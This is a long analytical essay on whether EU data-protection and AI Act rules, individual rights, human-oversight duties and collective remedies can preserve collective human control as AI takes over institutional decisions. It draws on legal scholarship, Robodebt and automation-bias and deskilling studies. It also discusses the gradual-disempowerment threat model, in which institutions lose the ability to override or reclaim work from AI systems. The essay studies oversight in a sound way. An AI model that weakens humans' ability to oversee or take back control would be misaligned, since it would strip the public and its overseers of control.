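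None of these replies gives a probability. They make a better case for measures that would do little harm if the hypothesis is wrong than for reserving whole classes of decisions for people. One such measure would be to require lenders to record how often their staff depart from a score. Germany could have done so this spring, but Section 37a does not include that requirement. It does require whoever creates a score to keep the information needed to explain it for a year.

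## The case that rules for individual harm cannot protect collective control

Under Germany's new scoring law, a person can contest a decision based on her credit score, but not a banking system in which scores decide every loan. Some legal scholars think gaps like this follow from the way individual rights work, and that stricter enforcement would not close them. In their view, the rules protect each person against decisions about her, but people can only hold collective control together.

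These scholars were writing about discrimination, political manipulation and online advertising, so their criticism needs some adapting before it applies to structural disempowerment.

### Harm to an interest that everyone shares

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, made this argument while the AI Act was still a proposal. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, separates individual, collective and societal harm, using biased facial recognition as an example. A man whom the police stop because the system misreads darker skin suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone the system treats this way. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, including people who never pass a camera. In this example, that interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The loss of collective human control would be a societal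 harm, because Smuha uses "collective" only for a sum of individual harms.

Her example from public administration comes closest to the disempowerment hypothesis. Officials who use AI to award benefits or detect tax fraud may lack the knowledge to judge whether its output is justified, and where backlogs are large, a thorough review becomes merely a source of delay. This harms wrongly refused claimants, but it also harms people who never claim anything, because officials become less accountable for whether their decisions are lawful. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and to build up from practices that each do little damage. So many organisations may contribute to it that nobody can trace the cause. The fifteen-year change in lending has all these features.

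Her definition of harm, a *wrongful* setback to an interest, fits less well because perhaps nobody did anything wrong in the lending example. A court would ask who had broken which duty. Environmental law, her model, deals with this partly by setting limits, so a factory that exceeds its permit breaks the law even if its own smoke makes nobody ill. The AI Act and the GDPR set no comparable limit on the share of a country's lending that banks may leave to machines.

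### Consent that affects other people

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, explains in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* why individual consent can't settle the matter either. In her account, data creates a vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data, and most reforms try to strengthen the person's position in it. Data also creates horizontal relations, because facts about one person reveal facts about others who resemble her. Someone who sends her DNA to a testing company also discloses information about her relatives, but as Viljoen writes, "I cannot consent on behalf of another".

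A borrower who lets a bank learn from her repayments helps train a model that the bank will use to assess strangers. If she refuses, the model will hardly change, and the bank will assess her by what it has learned from people like her. Either way, she has no say over how the bank lends. Viljoen concludes that the law has to govern data at the level of whole populations, ideally by democratic means.

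Viljoen considers a use of data wrongful if it creates or worsens unequal relations such as exploitation or domination. This differs from asking whether people still have collective control. If AI systems lent to rich and poor on equally fair terms that neither could change, there might be little wrong under Viljoen's test unless dependence on the system counts as domination. She also thinks the law might permit or even require some data collection if it serves equality, so her argument isn't against automation as such.

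More recent critics of European data protection focus on groups that software creates. The GDPR covers information about identifiable people, so a lender can learn from anonymised records that customers with a certain spending pattern tend to repay late, and the people in those records have no rights over the finding. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed a right for groups to lodge complaints. The final Act omits that right, though it mentions groups in several places, such as people who share a vulnerability because of age or disability. Even a right for groups would need a group that suffers a distinct harm, and in the lending example everybody loses the same thing.

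Other critics worry about the opposite problem. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that EU legislators weakened the protection of human rights when they moved from the GDPR's rights to a risk-based approach. Both complaints can be right, because an individual right can do a lot for the person who holds it but very little for a public that has lost its say over credit.

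### The argument in steps

Applied to the rights to an explanation or a review, the argument runs like this:

- Each right belongs to an identifiable person and arises from a decision about her, usually one with adverse effects.
- She can win an explanation, a review or a correction of that decision.
- Institutions can stop needing people through decisions that are accurate and that the people concerned accept.
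- An institution can therefore honour all of these rights while the public loses control of it.

It follows only that such rights are not enough by themselves. They might still help by keeping some human judgement necessary, as the optimists argue.

Most of the dispute is about whether, and on what scale, institutions can stop needing people through accurate, welcome decisions. A further, moral objection is that if everyone accepts the decisions about them, the result may be what people want, and a critic who calls it a loss is substituting her judgement for theirs. The best reply is that each borrower chose a quick answer for herself, but nobody asked her whether the country should keep a banking system it can redirect.

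The AI Act's oversight duties do not depend on an affected person, but they apply to each AI system separately. In 2021 Smuha criticised the Commission's draft for assessing each system in isolation, without considering the cumulative or long-term effects of widespread use. The final Act meets some of her other criticisms. Its ban on manipulative AI covers significant harm to groups as well as to individuals, and it gives people rights to complain and to receive an explanation, which the draft lacked. But providers still manage risk one system at a time, and the Commission can still add a use to the high-risk list only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

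Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, call the mentions of democracy and the rule of law that the Parliament added throughout the text "little more than rhetorical flourishes", because the Act kept the product-safety foundations of the first proposal. This criticism counts against the optimists' reply that fundamental rights include democracy. Smuha and Yeung also doubt whether the Act's main legal basis, the EU's power to make rules for the internal market, can support aims unrelated to the market. A judge who read a duty to preserve democratic control of credit into Article 14 might therefore expose that duty to a challenge.

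### A claims office that grants every explanation

Suppose a public office decides 1,000,000 benefit claims a year, and each claim takes an official 20 minutes. That is about 333,000 hours, or 208 staff working 1,600 hours a year. The office then buys an AI system that reads each claim, checks the records and proposes a decision, which an official confirms or changes in 2 minutes. The same work now needs about 21 staff.

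The office refuses 100,000 people a year. One in a hundred asks for an explanation, and all 1,000 get a good one that sets out the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Even if each explanation takes an official an hour, writing them all takes less than one full-time post. Suppose the system also makes fewer mistakes than the officials did. The office has then fully met its duty to explain, while losing nine tenths of the people who could run it without the system.

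The remaining 21 officials could decide about 100,000 claims a year by the old method. If a minister wanted to change how the office judges hardship and the supplier could not or would not adapt the system, the office would have to keep its current policy or leave 900,000 people waiting each year.

Using the right more often would make only a limited difference. If all 100,000 refused claimants asked for an explanation and each explanation took half an hour, the office would need another 31 staff. That would bring it to 52, a quarter of its former size. The 900,000 people whose claims succeeded would have no reason to ask for one.

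The other rules would make little difference. Article 14 requires a system that officials can understand, override and stop, and a system with 21 officials can meet that requirement. Even if the two-minute check were too cursory to take the decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, a benefits statute could authorise the automation and give claimants a review on request.

A sceptic would find the example less alarming. Computers have been replacing clerks for decades, and claimants here get their money sooner. The loss might also be reversible. If each official could train two newcomers a year, and those newcomers could then train others at the same rate, the office would grow from 21 officials to 63 after one year and 189 after two, and would regain its old size early in the third. But this assumes that the 21 still know the old method and can stop deciding claims while they teach. If the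 office waits until they have retired, nobody will be left to teach it.

One shrinking office does not amount to structural disempowerment either. For the hypothesis to hold, something similar would have to happen in tax offices, banks, courts and newsrooms, without new work appearing that those institutions depend on people to do. This would be hard to detect, since neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires anyone to count how many people could still run an institution without its AI.

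### Gaps in the economy, culture and the state

The claims office decides about people one by one, but many activities that shape a society don't involve a decision about anyone in particular. Annex III lists the AI Act's high-risk uses exhaustively, and Smuha and Yeung point out that the Act creates no new legal duties for systems outside its risk categories. The table compares some activities in the three domains the hypothesis covers with that list and the GDPR's conditions. It leaves out other laws and the AI Act's separate duties on systemic risk.

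| Domain | Activity | What the rules cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Replacing workers | Systems that select, promote, dismiss or monitor individual workers | An employer's decision to buy a system that makes the jobs unnecessary |
| Economy | Firms' internal decisions | Decisions about individual staff or customers in listed areas | Investment, production and most pricing |
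| Culture | Recommender systems | Systems intended to influence how people vote | Systems designed to hold attention, whatever their effect on opinion |
| Culture | AI-written news | A duty to label text on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility | How much of the news people write, and how carefully they review the rest |
| State | AI-drafted policy | Systems that help judges to interpret facts and law | Systems that help ministries to choose and draft policies |
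| State | Budgeting | Decisions about one person's benefits | How much money each programme or region receives |

Recommender systems fit the individual approach especially badly. Choosing the next video for someone is an automated decision based on her personal data, so it meets part of the test in Article 22 of the GDPR. But a single video hardly ever has a legal or similarly significant effect. Any effect on a country's culture comes from billions of such choices, none of which is worth contesting. The Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act would have classed the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final text left this out.

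Only the news row includes an incentive for human review, because publishers who don't want the label can avoid it by keeping an editor. But the exemption doesn't specify how long the review must take, and publishers willing to label their articles don't need a reviewer at all.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tie the high-risk list closely to individuals, even in lending. A system that scores only companies is outside the list. So is the assessment of an owner who backs a company's loan with her own money, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders count as natural persons, but one example says that a system does not evaluate a natural person if it scores an unincorporated business using only business data. On that reading, a bank could use AI to score most farms without an oversight duty under the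 Act, even for single loans.

Another passage in the draft might bring some of this lending back under the high-risk rules. The guidelines treat several AI systems as one for classification when they jointly "materially influence an individual decision". Suppose a bank's allocation model cuts the budget for farms and thereby raises the score that individual farmers need. The allocation model could then belong to a high-risk credit-scoring system, and its overseers would have to understand both parts. This would be better than requiring no oversight of the allocation. But it would cover the allocation only so far as it affected natural persons, and the overseers' task would still be to protect those borrowers. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the final wording may differ.

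### Whether individual rights add up

Defenders of individual rights can reply that many small claims together may achieve what one cannot. OQ's case over a refused loan probably contributed to a new scoring method for all of SCHUFA's customers. How far this generalises depends on whether enough people use their rights and whether anyone enforces them.

Smuha names three obstacles. The knowledge gap problem is that people often don't know an AI system has harmed them. The threshold problem is that the harm may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The egocentrism problem is that people give up their protection in return for something they want, such as a free service. The AI Act has since reduced the knowledge gap a little by requiring deployers to inform people when a listed system helps make decisions about them, but it does nothing comparable about the other two obstacles. CK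 spent years in litigation over a phone contract worth €10 a month, and most people in her position would surely have found another operator.

The case law also suggests that few people pursue these rights through the courts. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but the CJEU did not rule on Article 22 until December 2023, in OQ's case. This is weak evidence about everyday use, because companies may answer many requests without dispute. Counts of requests and answers would be more informative, but the GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish them.

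Article 85 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets any natural or legal person complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. A trade union or a farmers' association could therefore complain without having been harmed. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* has the same wording, so the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change this right.

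However, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) point out in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that the Act does not require the authority to respond to a complaint or investigate it, and provides no judicial check on what the authority does. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must handle a complaint and inform the complainant of the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if it fails to. The legislators' reason for doing less, given in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, who work for the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, call that assumption misguided. They note that the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive, which had served to justify the Act's limited approach to redress.

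Collective actions deal with the threshold problem more directly, because one organisation can bear a cost that no single person would. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit body act for people who have given it a mandate. Member states may also let such bodies act without a mandate, though not to claim compensation. In a case brought by Germany's consumer federation against Meta, the CJEU ruled in 2022 that an organisation acting without a mandate need not first identify a particular person whose data the company has misused. It is enough that the processing is liable to affect the rights of identifiable people.

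The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 goes further by requiring every member state to allow actions under it. It now covers both the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation that wants to stop an infringement needs no mandate from consumers and doesn't have to prove that any of them lost money. Consumers have to express a wish to be part of the case, explicitly or tacitly, only if the organisation seeks compensation for them.

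The directive protects the "collective interests of consumers", which is the closest these rules come to protecting a group rather than an individual. But it covers only infringements by traders. It would probably not apply to the claims office, and it does not protect workers as workers or farmers as businesses. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier add that actions under the directive are expensive and hard to fund, and that each member state decides how to reduce the costs.

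Most importantly, all of these routes require someone to have broken a rule. An association could sue a bank for concealing how its scoring works, but not for lending accurately and lawfully with hardly any people involved, even if it sued on behalf of a million satisfied customers.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is good evidence for both sides. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. From 2016 the process was largely automated. If the figures differed and the recipient did not clear up the discrepancy, software could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money. The method used simple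 arithmetic and no AI, but it replaced work that officials had done, such as obtaining payslips from employers.

Individual remedies worked for the people who used them. From 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal and kept using averages against everyone else. Decisions at this level of the tribunal were unpublished and set no binding precedent, so the next person had to start again, probably without knowing that others had won.

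A test case had much more effect. Victoria Legal Aid first went to the Federal Court for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, and the government cancelled her debt during the case. The lawyers then continued with a second client, Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and it soon conceded that Amato's debt was invalid. In May 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million, and it later agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action that had started in late 2019. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

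Critics of individual rights can point out that people had been winning at the tribunal for more than two years while the scheme continued. Defenders can answer that the cases which helped to end it were also about individual debts. Amato was one person, and the class action joined many people with the same complaint. The Federal Court cases differed from the tribunal cases mainly because the proceedings were public and carried legal weight beyond one claimant, and because the lawyers continued after the government cancelled their first client's debt. This supports the view that individual claims can together help to end such a scheme, if a country pays for legal aid and permits class actions.

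Robodebt is weaker evidence about structural disempowerment, because it was unlawful and wrong about a huge number of people, which gave lawyers many individual wrongs to combine. If the calculations had been correct and lawful, there would have been no test case or class action, even though officials would have done just as little of the checking. The litigation was about money and the validity of debts, and it did not oblige Centrelink to keep a particular number of officials who could investigate someone's income by hand.

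### Rights that do not need a victim

Smuha's solution borrows from environmental law, which sometimes lets the public act before anyone is harmed. She proposes that authorities assess an AI system's effects on democracy and the rule of law before adopting it, and that they publish the assessment and let people comment. An independent body would monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment. Anyone could obtain information about the systems that public authorities use, and go to court if an authority skipped the assessment or ignored the right to comment.

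The claims office would then have to publish its plans before buying the system. If the assessment included staffing, it would show the fall from 208 officials to 21, and the monitoring body could compare this with figures from other offices. A claimants' association could sue over a missing assessment without finding anyone whose claim the office had wrongly refused. But these rights are procedural, so the office could listen to every objection and still go ahead.

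Article 27 of the AI Act does a small part of this by requiring public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. It does not include the public right to comment that Smuha proposes. Smuha and Yeung expect the assessments to become a box-ticking exercise, partly because the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify them.

Smuha admits that harm to something like the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. A claims office is one of the easier cases. The share of its claims that staff could decide without the system fell from 100 per cent to 10, and an auditor could check that in a week. Culture has no obvious equivalent. A regulator could count the AI-written articles a country reads each year and still not know whether its people had less say over their common life.

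## Whether human overseers exercise control

The case for the existing rules depends on what the human overseers they require do. If the 21 officials left in the claims office approve whatever the system proposes, the public has no more influence through them than through the software alone. Researchers have studied in some detail whether overseers notice and correct a machine's errors.

### What oversight policies assume

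*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a paper by Ben Green of the University of Michigan that first circulated in 2021, reviews 41 official documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies lend legitimacy to algorithms that governments should be questioning.

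Green finds the rules on solely automated decisions the easiest to criticise because they do not cover most controversial public algorithms, where a person already makes the final decision. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed that gap in the EU.

Green thinks discretion helps less than people expect. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed that three times as many were correct as actually were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the score would release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts both cases as failures of oversight, which is fair if the aim is better decisions, but they differ for collective control. The officers had largely deferred to the system, while the judges still exercised their own judgement, though badly,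 and voters or a higher court can still intervene.

Rules that ask for "meaningful" input usually require overseers to be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. A more recent medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes the same problem among clinicians. This evidence concerns explanations given to overseers, so it doesn't undermine the right to an explanation of a refused applicant, who has good reason to look for a mistake.

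Green's charge about legitimacy is clearest in his account of *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that a score allowed to change some must be accurate and fair, which a judge's discretion does not ensure. The promise of human review had been enough for the court to allow the score.

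The public has the most say over whether to adopt a system, since a legislature or city council can refuse it before officials depend on it. Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it. His argument that oversight rules can weaken collective control is plausible, but he supports it with cases and does not estimate how many systems governments would have rejected without a promise of oversight, so the scale of the effect is unknown.

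### Who takes the blame

Oversight also affects who is held responsible for a failure. In the first known arrest in the United States caused by a faulty facial recognition match, Detroit police detained a Black man even though the match was clearly wrong. Green reports that representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and many people in the city had opposed its use.

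The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from researchers in computer science, psychology and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger as an illusion of human control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

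Green accepts that the detective was partly to blame. A more careful investigation would have cleared the man, and the arrest would have been unlawful under the AI Act's rule against acting solely on such a match. But the rule would also have directed attention to the detective. Residents can press a mayor to abandon a system that is nearly always wrong. If they believe one officer was careless, they are likely to be satisfied when the department punishes him, and the system stays in use.

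Companies may have a legal reason to prefer this arrangement. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the EU's proposed AI liability directive excluded systems in which a person played a role, which encouraged firms to describe their products as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, but a firm facing an ordinary negligence claim would still find it convenient to blame someone else's reviewer.

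### Experiments with wrong advice

The experiments closest to the AI Act's high-risk list concern hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made such decisions after receiving either fair or discriminatory advice from an AI. The professionals were equally likely to follow either kind, and in a conference abstract Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55 per cent. Five months after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this work that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

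These professionals departed from the advice almost half the time, but no more often when it was discriminatory. A record of how often staff disagree with a system would therefore have shown plenty of human influence here, even though that influence gave no protection against unfair advice. Such a record can help measure how far an institution still relies on people, but measuring whether those people catch errors needs a different test.

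Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a stronger effect among 528 people who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations chose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job 13 per cent more often.

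Because the candidates were about equally qualified, most of these shortlists would look defensible to anyone checking them one at a time. The bias lies in the pattern across many shortlists, so even a conscientious overseer who follows the Act's model and reviews individual outputs would struggle to see it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, found that doctors trained to use AI still reasoned worse when its recommendations contained errors. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per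 cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't measure the effect of the course.

Other recent experiments found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and participants followed incorrect advice in 3.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases, depending on the group. It measured only how often people accepted bad advice, not how often they missed problems because a system raised no alert. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, the AI improved participants' performance overall, and automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though the researchers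 caution that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect, and that pressure may make the resulting errors worse.

These percentages measure different things, which partly explains why they differ. For example, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports on an older study of 40 clinicians reading MRI scans for torn knee ligaments, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of their errors, not of the scans they read.

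Findings of automation bias also depend on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine relied on online workers who earn more by finishing quickly, and who judged matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The Joint Research Centre's professionals are a counterexample, since hiring and lending were their ordinary work.

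Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The same thing would probably happen in a bank where a reviewer can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it.

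Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong for experts doing familiar work, but about right for hurried reviewers of cases where nothing looks wrong. A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Wilson, Swana and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse where the AI outperformed the people and better where it did not. If that pattern holds, a reviewer's corrections help least when the system is good, which is also when institutions are most tempted to rely on it.

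### From single decisions to institutions

None of these experiments followed an institution over time. Researchers gave individuals a small number of cases, usually containing errors that the researchers knew how to correct. This is a good way to test whether someone reviewing a loan refusal will notice the mismatched debts, but it does not show whether a bank, a regulator or a parliament could change how the country lends.

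An institution may oversee an AI system better than its individual reviewers do. Auditors can compare approval rates across thousands of cases and find a bias that no single reviewer could see. Courts can stop a system, as a court in The Hague did with SyRI. Applicants may complain about errors that staff overlooked. A police chief can abandon facial recognition even if the force's officers trust it too readily.

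Before AI, recruiters would each have had their own preferences, and some of these would have cancelled out. In the résumé experiment, participants' choices moved in whichever direction the AI favoured. If recruiters at many employers each defer a little to similar systems, their choices could add up to a hiring policy that nobody chose. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment tested participants one at a time and for minutes, but under the disempowerment hypothesis, separate replacements of human judgement would combine in this way.

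The experiments can show that oversight fails to protect individuals. Even if overseers had caught every planted error, it would still be unclear who controlled the institution.

### Losing the skill to take over

Green relies on the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about what she called the ironies of automation. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to supervise the machine. Judging someone else's answer can be harder than working one out, and the supervisors get less practice at the latter. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes the problem for the AI Act in economic terms, arguing that the ability to override is invisible in the output and "decays precisely when the system is good".

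Its author runs a compliance firm. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article that makes a similar argument, also has no new data. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted. She may eventually stop noticing what a good contract would have contained, and nobody will see it happen because the contracts still look fine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct measurement. It compares doctors' unaided work before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent for the patients they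 still examined without it. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully account for. It also covers only a few months, so it does not show whether the skill would recover with practice.

An older experiment shows why such a loss would matter for oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent when it was right. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The system was simulated and wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these rates don't describe a real clinic. Even so, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as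 inexperienced ones to resist bad advice. Radiologists gain that experience by reading images, so if AI does most of the reading, hospitals will have fewer people able to catch its errors in twenty years' time.

Human overseers may not notice that they are losing control. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small interview pretest, found that most physicians did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, although deskilling came up as a risk. Such interviews show what doctors expect but don't measure what they can still do without AI.

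Skill matters for collective control because an institution cannot take work back if its staff cannot do it. The claims office could recover early in the third year if all 21 officials still knew the old method. Suppose only seven do, and each person who knows the method still trains two others a year. The office then has 21 competent people after one year, 63 after two and 189 after three, so losing two thirds of its skilled officials delays recovery by a year. If nobody knows the method, the office cannot start without outside help.

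On these assumptions, a general decline in skill is less dangerous than the loss of the last few people who can teach it. An office could guard against that loss cheaply by keeping a small group who regularly decide claims by hand, much as airlines have pilots fly without the autopilot. It could also borrow teachers from neighbouring offices. But if every benefits office in the country bought its system within the same few years, their experts would retire at about the same time, leaving no one to borrow. The government could then no longer return to deciding claims by hand, even though each manager had made a reasonable choice.

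### When oversight works

Defenders of the rules can reply that most of these experiments tested bad oversight. Participants were often rushed, had only the AI's output to rely on, or would have had to work harder to disagree with it. Green himself calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He cites evidence that people do better when they must record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, and an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

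Defenders most often name authority, time, independent information and training as the conditions for effective oversight, but the evidence for these is uneven. Authority is clearly necessary, but the American judges had it and often used it badly. The pathology experiment found no clear effect of time pressure on how often people deferred, though nine seconds per refusal is surely too short for anyone. According to the research Green reviews, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

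Giving overseers independent information about an AI's reliability has the most promising recent support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small or substantial.

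The traffic light came from three other language models, so the doctors oversaw the AI better because more AI was checking it. That may be an excellent tradeoff for patients, but its effect on collective control is ambiguous, because the hospital now needs four models and its doctors might still struggle without any of them. The models also came from different developers' families, which presumably matters because checkers that share a foundation model with the system they check may share its mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* includes this problem in its analysis.

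Gaube and colleagues describe effective oversight as something that people have to organise deliberately across several roles. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One person may correct individual outputs as they appear, another may monitor results over weeks and have the system retrained, and a compliance officer may enforce legal duties. In a bank, the person monitoring aggregate results could notice that refusals of young applicants had doubled, which a reviewer of individual files would probably miss.

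The framework also distinguishes degrees of effectiveness. At the least demanding level, which Gaube and colleagues call handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Detecting errors is harder, and getting people and AI together to outperform either alone is harder still. Handover may matter most for structural disempowerment, because a bank whose staff can take over lending can still choose to lend differently, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than they do. But Gaube and colleagues treat handover as a response to failure, and define oversight by the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. A system that works well but gradually leaves people unable to do the task themselves would not trigger a handover.

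### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for a regulator to find out whether a company meets these conditions. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that someone has warned the overseers about automation bias. This takes few resources, but a company can pass the checklist while its reviewers approve everything. Researchers can instead measure how many errors overseers catch at work, which gives the regulator much more information but takes far more resources. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing overseers only where it leaves doubt.

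They also identify obstacles that more money would not remove. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against, because definitions of fairness conflict. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat a test after it updates the system or changes its staff. Without concrete standards, a company could later defend almost any arrangement as the best available. The draft European standard on oversight may ease some of these problems.

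The experiments could be adapted into a workable test for routine decisions. Suppose a bank slips 100 applications with known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work over a few months, and the reviewers catch 60. Allowing for chance, their true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. A regulator could compare that with the rate at other banks, or set a minimum. The bank would have to ensure that the planted errors harmed no real applicants, and reviewers who knew about the test might be unusually careful for a while.

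This would test whether overseers protect individuals. Article 14 does not require it, nor does it require a test of whether the bank could take lending back from the model. For that second test, a regulator could ask the bank to switch the model off for a day each year and let its staff decide a sample of applications unaided. The result would show how many cases they could handle and how well. Banks would object to the cost and the slower service, but the exercise would reveal the loss of expertise while some of the people who could repair it were still employed.

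Neither test would work for the model that divides up a bank's lending. An examiner has to know the correct answer to plant an error, and the correct share for farms depends on what people want from their countryside and how much they are willing to pay for it. A bank's reviewers might catch every mismatched debt without having a view on how much farms should get or the authority to act on one.

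## Whether the rules hold when they become costly

A bank that switched off its lending model for a day each year to test its staff would lose money, while a competitor that skipped the test would not. Human reviewers also add costs that a competitor could avoid, and if the disempowerment hypothesis is right, they will become more and more expensive compared with the machine. A safeguard will then do little good unless firms, legislators and regulators keep to it after it has become a burden.

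### Why strict oversight becomes expensive

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand substantial control to AI systems, and perhaps to become unable to compete at all. AI systems may eventually make decisions faster and better than people. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. The law adds to the cost difference, because employers pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but very little of that kind for software.

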